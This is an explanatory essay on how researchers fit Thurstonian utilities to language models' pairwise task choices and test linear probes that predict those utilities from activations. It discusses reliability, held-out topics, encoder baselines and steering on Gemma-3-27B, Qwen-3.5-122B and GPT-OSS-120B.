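# Validating linear probes of language-model preferences against held-out utilities

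## How a model's choices become utilities and a probe learns to predict them

Large language models prefer some tasks to others. Given a choice of two tasks, Google's Gemma-3-27B strongly favours mathematics and fiction and avoids requests for harmful help. Researchers condense thousands of such choices into one number per task, called its utility, which places all the tasks on a single scale from least to most preferred. They then use a linear probe to predict the utility from the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes while it reads a text. The probe is a weighted sum of these activations. They tune the weights until the sum is close to the utility.

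Most of the method comes from two papers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) fitted utilities to the choices of 23 models to learn what values AI systems acquire in training. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B, which have 27 and 122 billion parameters. It looked for what it calls an evaluative representation, an internal signal for how favourable a task is to the model rather than what the task is about. Some theories of consciousness treat such signals as a necessary condition for experiences that feel good or bad. A probe that predicts utilities well is a first piece of evidence that a model has an evaluative representation. The strength of that evidence depends on which utilities the probe had to predict and what its training data already contained.

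### From choices to utilities

Gilg and colleagues put two tasks into one prompt and tell the model to complete one of them, starting its response with "Task A:" or "Task B:". Their earlier forum report, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives the full wording. This method measures what economists call a revealed preference, which is one inferred from action. Mazeika and colleagues mostly measured stated preferences instead. They described two states of the world, such as receiving a kayak or the United States adopting a carbon tax, asked which one the model would prefer, and accepted only a letter as the answer.

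The order of the options can distort either kind of answer. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" whichever option came first. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car. They interpret the constant "A" as indifference expressed under a forced choice, and they average over both orders, which turns it into an even split. Gilg and colleagues randomize the order of each pair when they estimate utilities, which removes the bias over many pairs but leaves some noise in each comparison.

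The forum report covers 10,000 tasks, which make about 50 million pairs. That is too many to compare, so it uses only about 15 comparisons per task. An algorithm from Mazeika and colleagues chooses the pairs. It starts with a random set, fits provisional utilities, and then looks for pairs whose utilities are close and whose members have had few comparisons so far. The model's answers on those pairs go into the next fit, and the cycle repeats. Close pairs are the most informative because a predictable answer barely changes the estimates.

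The fit itself uses a model of judgement that the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed in 1927. Each option has an average value μ, but its value varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve with variance σ². On each occasion the judge draws one value for A and one for B and takes the option with the higher draw. If the draws are independent, it follows that

P(A over B) = Φ( (μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²) ),

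where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, derive the most popular simplification: give every option the same variance of one half, so that the denominator becomes 1 and

P(A over B) = Φ(μA − μB).

If task A has μ = 1.2 and task B has μ = 0.4, the difference is 0.8, Φ(0.8) is about 0.79, and the model should pick A in about 79 of 100 presentations. If each option has a variance of 2, the denominator rises to 2, the probability becomes Φ(0.4), and A wins only about 66 times in 100, although the means are unchanged. A separate variance for each option therefore lets the fit distinguish tasks with steady results from tasks with erratic ones. Mazeika and colleagues estimate both μ and σ² for every option, while the forum report gives the simpler formula.

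With only two tasks, the win rate gives the score difference directly, so 79 wins in 100 imply a difference of 0.8. With thousands of tasks, no set of scores will reproduce every observed proportion, so the researchers choose the scores that make all the observed choices most probable. They maximise the sum of Cij · log Φ(μi − μj) over all pairs, where Cij counts how often task i beat task j. One score per option can also fit human choices well. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) fits such scores to the preferences of 303 Viennese students among six foreign universities. London gets 0.982 and Paris 0.561, which implies that London wins with probability Φ(0.421), or 0.66. Of the students, 186 preferred London, 91 preferred Paris and 26 had no preference. Splitting the undecided equally gives London 199 of 303, also 0.66.

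Utilities are hard to estimate at the ends of the scale. If a task loses every comparison, lowering its μ always makes the observed choices more probable, so the maximum-likelihood estimate goes to minus infinity. Cattelan describes penalties that keep such estimates finite. Harmful requests that a model almost never picks are the most likely to have this problem, so small differences among the least preferred tasks are probably less reliable than differences in the middle of the scale.

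The resulting score is the reference utility, which researchers use to check a probe. It has no natural zero, because adding 5 to every μ leaves the differences, and therefore the predicted choices, unchanged. Cattelan points out that two judges can make identical choices even if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all. The score also has no natural unit, and *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) sets σ to 1 for this reason. If the analyst in the example above had fixed each option's variance at 1 instead of one half, the same choices would have produced a difference of 1.13 instead of 0.8. Tsukida and Gupta compare such scores to temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, where differences are meaningful but the zero and the size of a degree are conventions.

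### From activations to predictions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer reads this vector and adds its result to it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) defines the residual stream at a given layer as the output of that layer's block, which is the input to the next block. In Gemma-3-27B, the vector has 5,376 entries, and each token has one at each of the 62 layers, so anyone training a probe must first choose which layer and token to read.

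Gilg and colleagues read the vector from Gemma at the end-of-turn token, a special marker that closes the user's message. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so this is the first token where the vector can reflect the complete message, and the model has not yet begun its answer. On Gemma, three neighbouring positions at the boundary between the user's turn and the model's gave almost the same fit, while an average over the words of the task did visibly worse. For Qwen, they used the last token before the answer begins.

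The utilities come from prompts with two tasks, but the activations come from prompts with one. The researchers give the model each task alone, as an ordinary request, and record the residual stream, because a utility belongs to a single task rather than a pair. The probe therefore has to score each task on its own, and to predict a choice one computes two scores and compares them. This design also prevents the probe from succeeding merely by detecting upcoming text. A reader of the forum report suggested that the probe might detect which of two options was about to appear in the answer. The author replied that the probe only ever receives one task's activations, so it cannot compare two options. Mazeika and colleagues likewise trained their probes on single outcomes.

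Training the probe means finding a weight vector w and a constant b such that w·x + b comes close to the reference utility μ, where x is the activation vector of a task. The standard method is ridge regression, which minimises

Σ (μi − w·xi − b)² + α‖w‖².

The sum runs over the training tasks, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) uses the same formula with a different target, high or low levels of a behavioural trait.

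The penalty α‖w‖² is needed because each Gemma activation has 5,376 entries, more than the 4,000 tasks that Gilg and colleagues use for training. With α at zero, that many free weights could match every training utility exactly, including measurement noise, so a perfect match would not show that the probe can predict utilities for new tasks. A positive α penalizes large weights and shrinks them most along directions in which activations hardly differ between tasks, because fitting the utilities there takes huge weights and mostly amplifies noise. If α is too large, the useful weights shrink too much as well. There is often a wide range of values between these extremes that work about equally well. On Gemma, raising α from 1,000 to 4,642 and then to 21,544 changed the fit on validation tasks only from 0.865 to 0.870 and then to 0.862.

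Gilg and colleagues call the resulting w the preference vector.

### Two measures of fit

Suppose a model has the reference utilities in the table below for five invented tasks. The third column shows an ordinary probe's predictions. The last column shows the predictions of a cruder probe, which detects only whether a request is harmful and gives each task the average utility of the harmful or harmless group it belongs to.

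| Task | Reference utility | Ordinary probe | Harm-only probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | 2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Write a short story | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Summarise an article | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Write a fake review | −1 | −0.8 | −1.5 |
| Explain how to bribe an official | −2 | −1.2 | −1.5 |

The main measure in this literature is the Pearson correlation r between predictions and utilities. To compute it, we subtract the mean from each column, multiply the two columns row by row and add up the products. We then divide by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squares. All the means here are already zero. For the ordinary probe, the products add up to 2.4 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.8 + 2.4 = 5.8 and the sums of squares are 3.92 and 10, so r = 5.8 / √39.2, or about 0.93.

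Multiplying all of that probe's predictions by 10 and adding 3 gives 15, 5, 9, −5 and −9, but r is still 0.93. Subtracting the mean removes the added 3, and the factor of 10 cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. This makes r suitable for utilities, whose zero and unit are conventions. It also means that r doesn't penalise ridge regression for shrinking predictions towards the average. However, r gives no information about how decisive the choices should be. Predictions with a tenth of the proper spread would have the same r, but Thurstone's formula would convert them into probabilities close to 50% for nearly every choice.

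Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the probe gives the higher score to the task that the model picked. Five tasks make ten pairs. If the model always picked the task with the higher utility, the ordinary probe would get nine right, because its only mistake is to score the story below the summary. But choices are noisy. Under the formula, the model has a probability of Φ(−1), about 0.16, of picking the bribery request over the fake review. If it did so in that one pair, the ordinary probe would score 8 out of 10, and the reference utilities themselves would score only 9. Even a perfect probe therefore can't be expected to get a perfect score. The forum report puts the ceiling for its Gemma data at about 87%, which is the figure to compare with its probe's 77%.

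The harm-only probe has a high r even though it cannot rank any two harmless requests, or any two harmful ones. Its products add up to 7.5, its sum of squares is also 7.5, and r = 7.5 / √75, or 0.87, which happens to match the figure Gilg and colleagues report for Gemma on new tasks. The probe has learnt one descriptive fact about the text that correlates with the model's preferences. The same worry appears in the forum report, about a probe that has merely learnt "is this math?". A single r on similar tasks cannot distinguish a probe that tracks preferences from one that tracks such a fact, but the harder tests that Gilg and colleagues ran can.

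### What to hold out

Gilg and colleagues split the 6,000 tasks in their current version into three sets, using 4,000 to fit the weights, 1,000 to choose α, and 1,000 for the final test. The second set matters because researchers can try many values of α, layers and token positions and keep whichever scores best. If they try twenty layers and report the best score, that score will be partly luck unless it comes from tasks that played no part in the choice.

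Test material is "held-out" if it influenced neither the weights nor the settings. How strict the test is depends on what is held out. Holding out individual tasks is the most lenient version, because a new algebra problem resembles hundreds of algebra problems in the training set. The harm-only probe would pass this version easily.

A stricter test also takes the test utilities from a separate measurement run. If one fit produces all the scores, training and test utilities share errors, because a training task's lucky win over a test task raises the training task's score and lowers the test task's. The forum report avoids this by running a second round of comparisons among 4,000 new tasks and fitting their utilities separately. Cattelan's account of paired comparisons explains why r is then the sensible measure. Two studies with no option in common do not share a scale, so the probe's predictions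 need not match the second set of utilities in level or spread.

Predicting utilities for a whole unseen topic is harder still. In a leave-one-topic-out test, Gilg and colleagues sort the tasks into 14 topics, train on 13, predict the remaining one, and repeat this for each topic. They then pool all the predictions and compute a single r. To do well, a probe must predict roughly the right average utility for an unfamiliar topic as well as order the tasks within it. This is difficult if, for example, the probe saw no harmful requests in training and so could not learn from them that harm lowers utility. But topics overlap, so a probe may still be able to use a task's content to predict its utility. Security questions resemble harmful requests, and descriptive features such as length or difficulty occur in every topic. Gilg and colleagues therefore add a baseline by training the same kind of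 probe on the output of a separate text encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which turns a text into a vector that represents its content. If the probe on the language model's activations beats this baseline, task content, at least as the encoder represents it, does not fully explain the fit. The comparison is conservative because the baseline trains on the same utilities and, as they concede, may pick up some evaluative structure too.

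The most demanding test keeps the tasks the same and changes the context. Gilg and colleagues put a sentence such as "You hate cheese" or a description of an evil character before the tasks, measure the model's choices again, and fit new utilities. They then record the activations with the added text in place and apply the original probe weights without retraining. A probe that still reproduced the model's original ranking would correlate with the new utilities only as strongly as the old utilities do, so a probe must exceed that correlation to pass. Passing is better evidence of an evaluative signal than any score on unseen tasks, because the task text is the same before and after. However, the added text is new content, and the researchers acknowledge that they do not hold every descriptive feature of the context fixed.

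### Steering

These tests all concern prediction, whereas steering is an intervention. The experimenter adds a multiple of a direction, here the preference vector, to the residual stream while the model runs, and checks whether its choices change. In the main experiment of Gilg and colleagues, the model sees two tasks, and they add the vector at one task's tokens and subtract it at the other's. They express the strength as a fraction of the average length of the residual-stream vector, so 0.05 means 5% of that length. The steering swing is the difference between how often the model picks the steered task at a positive strength and at a negative strength of equal size. The control is a random direction of the same length, because any large enough disturbance might change a choice.

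A probe can predict utilities very well and still fail this test. Ridge regression fits whatever in the activations varies with the utilities, whether or not later layers use it. Gilg and colleagues found this failure on Qwen-3.5-122B, where the probe predicted utilities well but steering along its direction hardly changed the model's choices. On Gemma, where steering does change choices, they ran a separate experiment that measured only prediction. They removed the preference vector's direction from the recorded activations, trained a new probe on what remained, removed that probe's direction too, and repeated the process. The later probes predicted held-out tasks from the same pool almost as well as the original, but lost most of the ability to predict utilities on unfamiliar topics. Several orthogonal directions can therefore each yield a high r, so we can't tell from a direction's r whether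 the model relies on it when choosing.

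## Utility Engineering, 2025: the first utility probes and the reliability of what they predict

Errors in the reference utilities limit what any test of a probe can show. Mazeika and colleagues, who trained the first utility probes in February 2025, therefore began by checking whether a single scale could summarise the models' choices. They assembled 500 short outcomes, from receiving a horse to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" In most experiments they repeated each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.0, which controls how random the answers are. Changing the temperature barely affected the average utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (r above 0.99 between settings), though the number of repetitions mattered somewhat more.

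No scale can represent circular choices, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. The rate of cycles fell sharply with model size and was below 1% for the largest models.

The researchers then tested how well the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices. They reduced the model's answers on each pair to a single preferred option and checked whether that option had the higher utility. Accuracy rose steadily with model size. Some of the rise probably comes from larger models giving more lopsided answers, since a pair that splits 95 to 5 is easier to predict than one that splits 55 to 45. The utilities also had some predictive power outside the forced-choice format. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from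 a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

### The first utility probes

Mazeika and colleagues trained their probes directly on the model's choices, whereas Gilg and colleagues fit the utilities first. The model processes one outcome, and the probe converts the model's hidden state into a mean and a variance. Thurstone's formula turns these values into choice probabilities, and training adjusts the probe's weights until those probabilities match the model's choices. The ordinary fit sets a mean and a variance freely for each outcome. The probe has to compute them all from the activations with one shared set of weights, so the ordinary fit is a natural baseline for it.

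Probe accuracy increased with layer depth and model size, approaching that of the ordinary fit in larger models. *AI Wellbeing* (Ren et al., 2026), a follow-up from the Center for AI Safety, applied the same method to conversations instead of outcomes. Its probes on twelve open-weight models predicted 82.9% of choices, compared with 84.6% for utilities fitted directly to the choices, according to Williams's *Do bots feel bad?* (2026). Guessing would get 50%, so the probes achieved 95% of the fitted utilities' improvement over chance (32.9 of 34.6 percentage points).

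### Objections about order and model size

In online discussion of *Utility Engineering*, critics pointed out that a model's answer sometimes depended more on the order of the options than on the options themselves. One reader concluded that the preferences were weak at best, and that answering habits might drown them out completely. Another replied that a Thurstonian model already allows for this, since order is one of many things that make a choice vary between occasions. The paper's first author pointed to the argument in an added appendix that a model expresses indifference when it always answers "A" or always answers "B", regardless of order.

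The appendix shows that when GPT-4o had no clear preference it tended to answer "A", while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Across many models, averaging over both orders made the utilities markedly better at predicting held-out choices. This is good evidence for averaging, but weaker evidence that order-dependent answers indicate indifference. Averaging would also help if a model had a mild preference and a stronger habit of picking the first option. Such a model would answer "A" in both orders and average 50%, just as an indifferent model with the same habit would, so the method can't distinguish a mild preference from none. The problem is worst for options of similar value, which the sampling algorithm prioritizes. The same ambiguity affects Gemma-3-27B. According to a footnote in the forum report *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, some of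 the model's apparently borderline pairs may be ones where it always picks the first task.

The other dispute was about scale. One reader suggested that small models might imitate an assistant's preferences just as large ones do, but that the questions measure small models' preferences less well and produce mostly noise. Someone answered that the probes' improvement with model size refutes this. The first reader objected that a larger model offers more possible probes to choose the best from, so the paper would need to show that utility probes improve faster with scale than probes for other properties. The reply was that there is no reason to expect faster improvement, because larger models generally represent things better and values need not be different.

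The rise in probe accuracy with model size doesn't establish that larger models have more orderly internal preferences. Utility Engineering trains its probes on a model's answers and scores them against other answers from the same model, so a small model's noisy answers would lower probe accuracy even if its internal preferences were perfectly orderly. And if probes for other properties improve just as fast, the trend is evidence of better representations in general, and only weak evidence about values.

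Picking the best probe may also favor larger models, because the reported accuracy for each model is the highest test accuracy across its layers, and larger models usually have more layers. Mazeika and colleagues also used the same preference data for the probes as for the ordinary fit, which suggests that they held out pairs of outcomes rather than whole outcomes. If so, the probe's training data included both outcomes in each test pair, as members of other pairs. With only 500 outcomes and often thousands of activation entries, the probe could in principle learn a separate score for each outcome, and would then match the ordinary fit without learning anything that generalizes to new outcomes. A control could test for this by shuffling the utilities among the outcomes and training the same probes on models of every size. Gilg and colleagues avoid the problem by testing on new tasks.

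### How noise lowers the fit

Even on new tasks, the utilities a probe is meant to predict contain measurement error. Repeating the measurement gives an estimate of the size of this error. In the forum report, utilities from three repeat runs with different random seeds correlated with the original ones at r = 0.94.

To see what this implies for a probe, suppose that a run gives each task the score

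m = μ + e,

where μ is the average score the task would get over very many runs and e is the error in this one. If the errors are unrelated to μ, the two variances add up. The reliability of the scores is the share of their variance that comes from μ:

reliability = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + Var(e)).

Two runs with equal amounts of independent error have only μ in common, so the correlation between them equals the reliability, here 0.94.

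Now let p be the probe's predictions. If they are unrelated to the errors, the covariance of p with m is the same as its covariance with μ. But a correlation also divides by the standard deviations, and errors make the standard deviation of m larger than that of μ by a factor of 1/√reliability. The correlation shrinks by the same factor:

observed r = true r × √reliability.

When the utilities have a reliability of 0.94, even a perfect probe could reach an r of only √0.94, or about 0.97. The current version of Gilg and colleagues' paper reports r = 0.867 on held-out tasks from Gemma. Dividing by 0.97 gives a corrected r of about 0.89.

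The correction is small. Squaring the correlation of 0.867 shows that the probe accounts for about 75% of the variance in the measured utilities. Noise explains 6 percentage points of the missing 25%, and the other 19 are variation in the utilities that the probe fails to predict, so better measurement alone would close only about a quarter of the gap.

Pairwise accuracy leaves more room for improvement. The forum report's accuracy is 77%, against a ceiling of about 87%. Guessing would achieve 50%, so the result covers 27 of the 37 points between chance and the ceiling, or 73%. The wellbeing probes reach 95%, but on different models and material, and the forum report's test uses new tasks and a separate measurement run.

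The corrected figure of 0.89 depends on several assumptions, including that the reliability of 0.94 applies to the utilities in the test. That reliability comes from the forum report, while the uncorrected 0.867 comes from the current version, which has a smaller task pool and its own measurement run for testing. If the reliability of that run were only 0.80, the corrected figure would be 0.97 and the probe would look almost perfect. Underestimating the reliability therefore makes the probe look better than it is.

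Another assumption is that the errors are independent of the probe's predictions, which the separate test run makes much more plausible. The repeat runs must also be about as noisy as the original. If they were noisier, the original would be more reliable than 0.94.

Finally, reliability depends on how much the tasks differ. Suppose the utilities across all topics have a true variance of 0.94 and an error variance of 0.06. If the true variance within one topic is 0.20 and the error variance is unchanged, the reliability within that topic is 0.20/0.26, or 0.77, and a perfect probe could reach a correlation of only 0.88. A probe may therefore do worse within a topic than across the whole pool simply because the tasks are more alike.

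### Biases that repeat runs miss

In the formula, μ is the average result of the procedure, which may differ from what the model prefers. For example, the instruction to choose a task and complete it might make short tasks more attractive. Every repeat run uses the same instruction, so the runs would share this bias and reliability would stay high. A probe could then raise its score by learning to detect short tasks. Correcting for attenuation would raise the score further, because the correction treats the bias as part of the true utility.

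Detecting such a bias requires changing the procedure. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions from English into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and put the question after long software-engineering logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. Gilg and colleagues instead varied the task pool by leaving out one data source at a time, which changed the remaining utilities only modestly. But all these checks kept the forced choice between two options.

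Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, varied the question format. He presented eight models with 15 outcomes related to AI welfare, such as shutdown and loss of memory, in five formats, with five repetitions of each. One format was a forced choice with Mazeika and colleagues' exact wording. Another asked the model to predict which option it would choose. In two others, the model collected points, but one option also had a downside, and the score was the level of downside at which the model stopped taking the points. One of these two formats described the levels in numbers and the other in words.

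Forced choices correlated with the model's predictions of those choices at r = 0.99. Their correlation with the points formats was 0.01 for numbers and −0.29 for words. Repeating the same questions would not have revealed this disagreement. Hung also estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a model's ranking of the outcomes would generalise to new formats. Doubling the repetitions from five to ten raises the estimate only from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the formats from five to ten raises it to 0.516.

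These results are a reason for caution about forced-choice utilities, but they are too weak to show that the utilities are arbitrary. With 15 outcomes, a correlation of 0.01 has a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.5, so moderate agreement remains possible. Hung had to write part of the wording for the verbal format himself, and he acknowledges that an error there could have produced the negative correlation. Three of the eight models gave too few usable answers to estimate generalisation. Shutdown and memory loss are also unusual subjects, and developers may have trained models to give particular answers about them. Choices between a maths problem and a short story could well be more stable across formats, but the 0.94 from repeat runs is not evidence of that.

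### GPT-OSS-120B: a good overall fit with a poor reference

Problems in the reference can also affect only some of the tasks, and a single reliability figure won't reveal them. In one example, the forum report's author repeated the whole procedure on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The best probe reached r = 0.915 on held-out tasks at layer 18, compared with 0.864 at layer 31 for Gemma. By this number alone, the larger model has the better probe.

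On safety-related topics, however, the probe did poorly. It did better on these topics when the training data excluded them, although training on a topic normally helps. The author attributes this to errors in the utilities. GPT-OSS-120B refused to answer about 35% of the time on harmful requests, 34% on security and legal questions, and 26% on attempts to manipulate the model. These refusals probably distorted the Thurstonian estimates, so including the topics in training added noise.

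When the model refuses both tasks, the comparison has no winner. If a task has 15 comparisons and the model refuses in 35% of them, only about 10 are left, which makes the estimate noisier. The pattern of refusals could be a bigger problem than their number. The model has more reason to refuse when both tasks are harmful than when it can do a harmless one instead. A harmful task's remaining comparisons would then mostly be losses to harmless tasks, which show that harmful tasks rank low but give little information about their order relative to each other.

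This account is plausible, but the forum report doesn't test it. One could test it by refitting the utilities with refusal as a third possible answer, or by measuring the repeat-run correlation separately for each topic. A low correlation on the safety topics would mean that noise explains the poor fit there, while a high one would mean that the problem is in the probe or in a bias common to all the runs.

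The overall r of 0.915 can hide this problem. The harm-only probe also had a high r, although it could not rank harmful requests, which are the most important tasks for studying harmful behaviour with a preference probe.

### Other measures to use as a reference

Researchers could also check a probe against a measure other than task choice. Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety wanted to measure how good or bad an experience is for a model, in a functional sense that leaves open whether the model feels anything. They showed each model pairs of conversation transcripts, formatted as if it had taken part, and asked which conversation had made it "more happy / less sad". They then fitted Thurstonian utilities to the answers. Separately, they asked the models to rate how happy each conversation had made them, from 1 to 7.

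Williams reports an average correlation of 0.47 between comparison utilities and ratings across 42 models, with closer agreement in larger ones. Noise alone is unlikely to explain such a low average. When both measures contain errors, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the true correlation were 1 and the measures were equally reliable, each would have a reliability of about 0.47, far below the 0.94 for Gemma's task utilities. Comparisons and ratings therefore probably measure partly different things, at least in smaller models. Even a probe that perfectly predicted the comparison utilities would correlate with the ratings at only 0.47 on average, so a researcher who switched from one measure to the other would also need to change the standard for a good fit.

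The Center for AI Safety also argues that its measures reflect something in common. Its researchers optimised texts and images to win forced-choice comparisons, and these inputs also raised the models' self-reported happiness and made their responses more positive in tone. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed one measure and the others changed too. But the common factor may not be wellbeing. Williams argues that existing experiments do not adequately separate pleasant or unpleasant states from preferences, value judgements or role-play. A model might pick the kinder conversation because it judges kindness to be good, or because that is what a happy assistant would choose.

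Behaviour in a different setting would be a more independent reference. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) compared what models said they preferred with what they did in a virtual environment, where they could move around and choose between alternatives, first freely and then with costs and rewards attached. Hung notes that stated preferences and behaviour sometimes disagreed. If a probe trained on forced choices also predicted where a model went in such an environment, and what costs it accepted to go there, its success would be hard to attribute to the question's wording.

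## Gemma-3-27B: predicting utilities of unseen tasks and topics

The probe that Gilg and colleagues trained on Gemma-3-27B predicts forced choices between tasks, so the doubts about that format apply to it too. It predicts these choices well, even for new tasks and for topics missing from its training data.

The current version of their paper draws its 6,000 tasks from five public collections. WildChat contains real requests to ChatGPT, Alpaca contains short instructions, and MATH contains competition problems. BailBench contains harmful requests that models tend to refuse, and STRESS-TEST contains prompts that pressure a model into ethically questionable help. The table shows the probe's fit on the 1,000 test tasks, whose utilities were measured in a separate run, and its fit in the leave-one-topic-out test. The values in brackets are r², the share of variance in the utilities that the probe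 explains.

| Model | r on unseen tasks | r on unseen topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 (75%) | 0.834 (70%) |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 (89%) | 0.872 (76%) |

Gemma's probe loses little when the topic is new, only 4% of r. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) found a larger loss when it tested probes on collections of texts by language learners. On an agreement scale where 1 is perfect, a linear probe on a small Qwen model scored 0.682 on new texts from familiar collections and 0.451, a third less, when a whole collection was new. The two papers use different measures, but the second result shows that a probe can do well on familiar material and much worse elsewhere.

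Qwen's probe loses more accuracy than Gemma's when moving from unseen tasks to unseen topics. It explains 14 percentage points more of the variance than Gemma's on unseen tasks but 6 points more on unseen topics, so about half of its lead depends on having trained on the same topics. Part of the rest may come from Qwen's utilities being less noisy. Since r can't exceed the square root of the reliability, Qwen's r of 0.943 implies that its test utilities have a reliability of at least 0.89, if their errors are independent of the probe's predictions.

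The pooled r of 0.834 on the topic test is hard to interpret because it combines two abilities, placing each topic at the right level and ordering the tasks within it. Suppose half of the variance in utilities lies between topics. A predictor that used only each topic's true average would then reach an r of √0.5, or about 0.71. The 0.834 could therefore come from excellent topic averages with mediocre ordering within topics, or from a more even mixture of the two.

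The topic labels are also imperfect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned them, and a Gemini model chose the same main topic 88.2% of the time on 2,822 tasks whose labels both classifiers used. A maths problem mislabelled as "coding" would stay in the training set when maths is the held-out topic. A few such tasks among thousands probably don't matter much, but they make the test somewhat easier than one on fully unseen topics.

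### Other scores for the same model

The current version reports several more held-out scores for Gemma. In a sweep over 20 layers, the probe that reads the token naming the model's role has its best r, 0.835, at layer 29. The probe that reads the end-of-turn token has its best, 0.825, at layer 32. An appendix on steering gives 0.874 for the layer where the researchers steer Gemma, which is layer 23 in their main experiment.

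Sampling error can account for some of these differences. To get an interval for a correlation, one usually converts it to

z = ½ ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) ),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n test tasks. An r of 0.867 becomes a z of 1.32. With 1,000 tasks, the 95% interval runs from 1.26 to 1.38, which converts back to an r between 0.85 and 0.88. The 0.874 lies comfortably inside this interval.

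The sweep's 0.825 lies well outside that range, and the choice of layer and token doesn't explain it. The paper mainly uses layer 32 and the end-of-turn token elsewhere, and the validation tasks gave 0.870 at that layer. If 0.825 and 0.867 came from two separate sets of 1,000 tasks, they would be more than three standard errors apart. The sweep must differ in its training tasks, its test tasks or some setting, and Gilg and colleagues do not say which. The steering appendix can't be using the sweep's scores either, because no layer in the sweep gets above 0.835. The sweep is therefore useful for comparing layers, but not for judging how good the main probe is. Qwen's scores are more consistent, at 0.943 in the main result, 0.946 at layer 38 in the steering appendix, and about 0.94 on a subset of 1,207 tasks.

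The size of the test pool is also unclear. The main text gives 1,000 tasks, but the appendix with the detailed results gives "a held-out 4,000-task pool". The two figures can't describe the same split, since 4,000 training tasks and 4,000 test tasks would exceed the total of 6,000. The larger figure may be left over from the earlier forum report, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, which measured 4,000 new tasks for evaluation and used 2,000 of them to choose α and 2,000 for the test. Or it may refer to the topic test, since holding out each topic in turn within the 4,000 training tasks would give 4,000 pooled predictions.

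This hardly affects the precision of the result, because 4,000 tasks would only narrow the interval to between 0.86 and 0.87, but it matters more for independence. If the topic test did reuse the training tasks, its utilities came from the same measurement run as the probe's training targets, and only the 0.867 was measured against utilities from a separate run.

The scores in the forum report were 0.86 on unseen tasks and 0.82 across topics, close to the current ones. That version used 10,000 training tasks, 12 topics, layer 31 and the marker that opens the model's turn. Too many things changed between the versions to isolate the effect of any one of them, including the size of the training set, but the similar scores suggest that the result isn't due to one particular split.

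### Choosing where to read

The exact layer matters little on Gemma. In the sweep by Gilg and colleagues, the scores plateau from layer 26 to layer 35 and decline slowly up to layer 59.

The probes' weight vectors point in similar directions from about layer 26 onward. Any two probes from these layers have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), and those from neighbouring layers reach 0.8 or more. A probe trained at one of these layers also predicts well from the activations of another. Probes from layers 2 to 17 are almost at right angles to the late ones and transfer poorly.

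At layer 2, though, when only a few of Gemma's 62 layers have processed the text, the probe already reaches an r of about 0.6. It seems much more likely that the probe uses words and simple signs of topic than that the model has already computed how much it favours a task. If so, shallow features can predict more than a third of the variance in utilities. An r of 0.6 on unseen tasks, though a strong correlation in many other fields, would then be no evidence of an evaluative representation. The researchers found no distinct layer at which the preference direction emerges, and the fit improves gradually through the first half of the network.

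### How much the text alone predicts

The forum report also trained probes to predict the instruction-tuned Gemma's utilities from two other sets of vectors, which gives a better idea of what the instruction-tuned model adds. One set came from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small text encoder, and the other from Gemma's base model, the network before it was trained to be an assistant. Across topics, the correlation was 0.35 for the encoder, 0.63 for the base model and 0.82 for the instruction-tuned model, which correspond to 12%, 40% and 67% of the variance.

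The first of these comparisons did not hold up with a stronger baseline. One reader objected that MiniLM, an encoder with 22 million parameters, was not a fair baseline for a model with 27 billion, and suggested Qwen3-Embedding-8B instead. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), MiniLM's vectors have 384 entries and the larger encoder's have 4,096, which is much closer to Gemma's 5,376. The author agreed with the reader, ran the test, and reported that the new encoder nearly matched the base model's performance, with a similar pattern across topics.

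Content alone therefore predicts far more than the original baseline suggested. If the new encoder scored just under 0.63, it accounted for nearly 40% of the variance, about three times as much as MiniLM. The gap between the probe and its baseline narrowed only because the baseline improved, and a still better encoder might narrow it again. But the assistant's 67% is still well above what either the encoder or the base model achieved.

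The current version uses the stronger encoder. Gilg and colleagues report its scores only in a chart, but they state that both language-model probes beat it on correlation and pairwise accuracy, and that the gap widens on unseen topics. An encoder probe can learn the typical utility of each familiar topic, so it should do best when the test tasks come from those topics. On unseen topics it can't rely on those typical values, and its performance drops more than that of the language-model probes.

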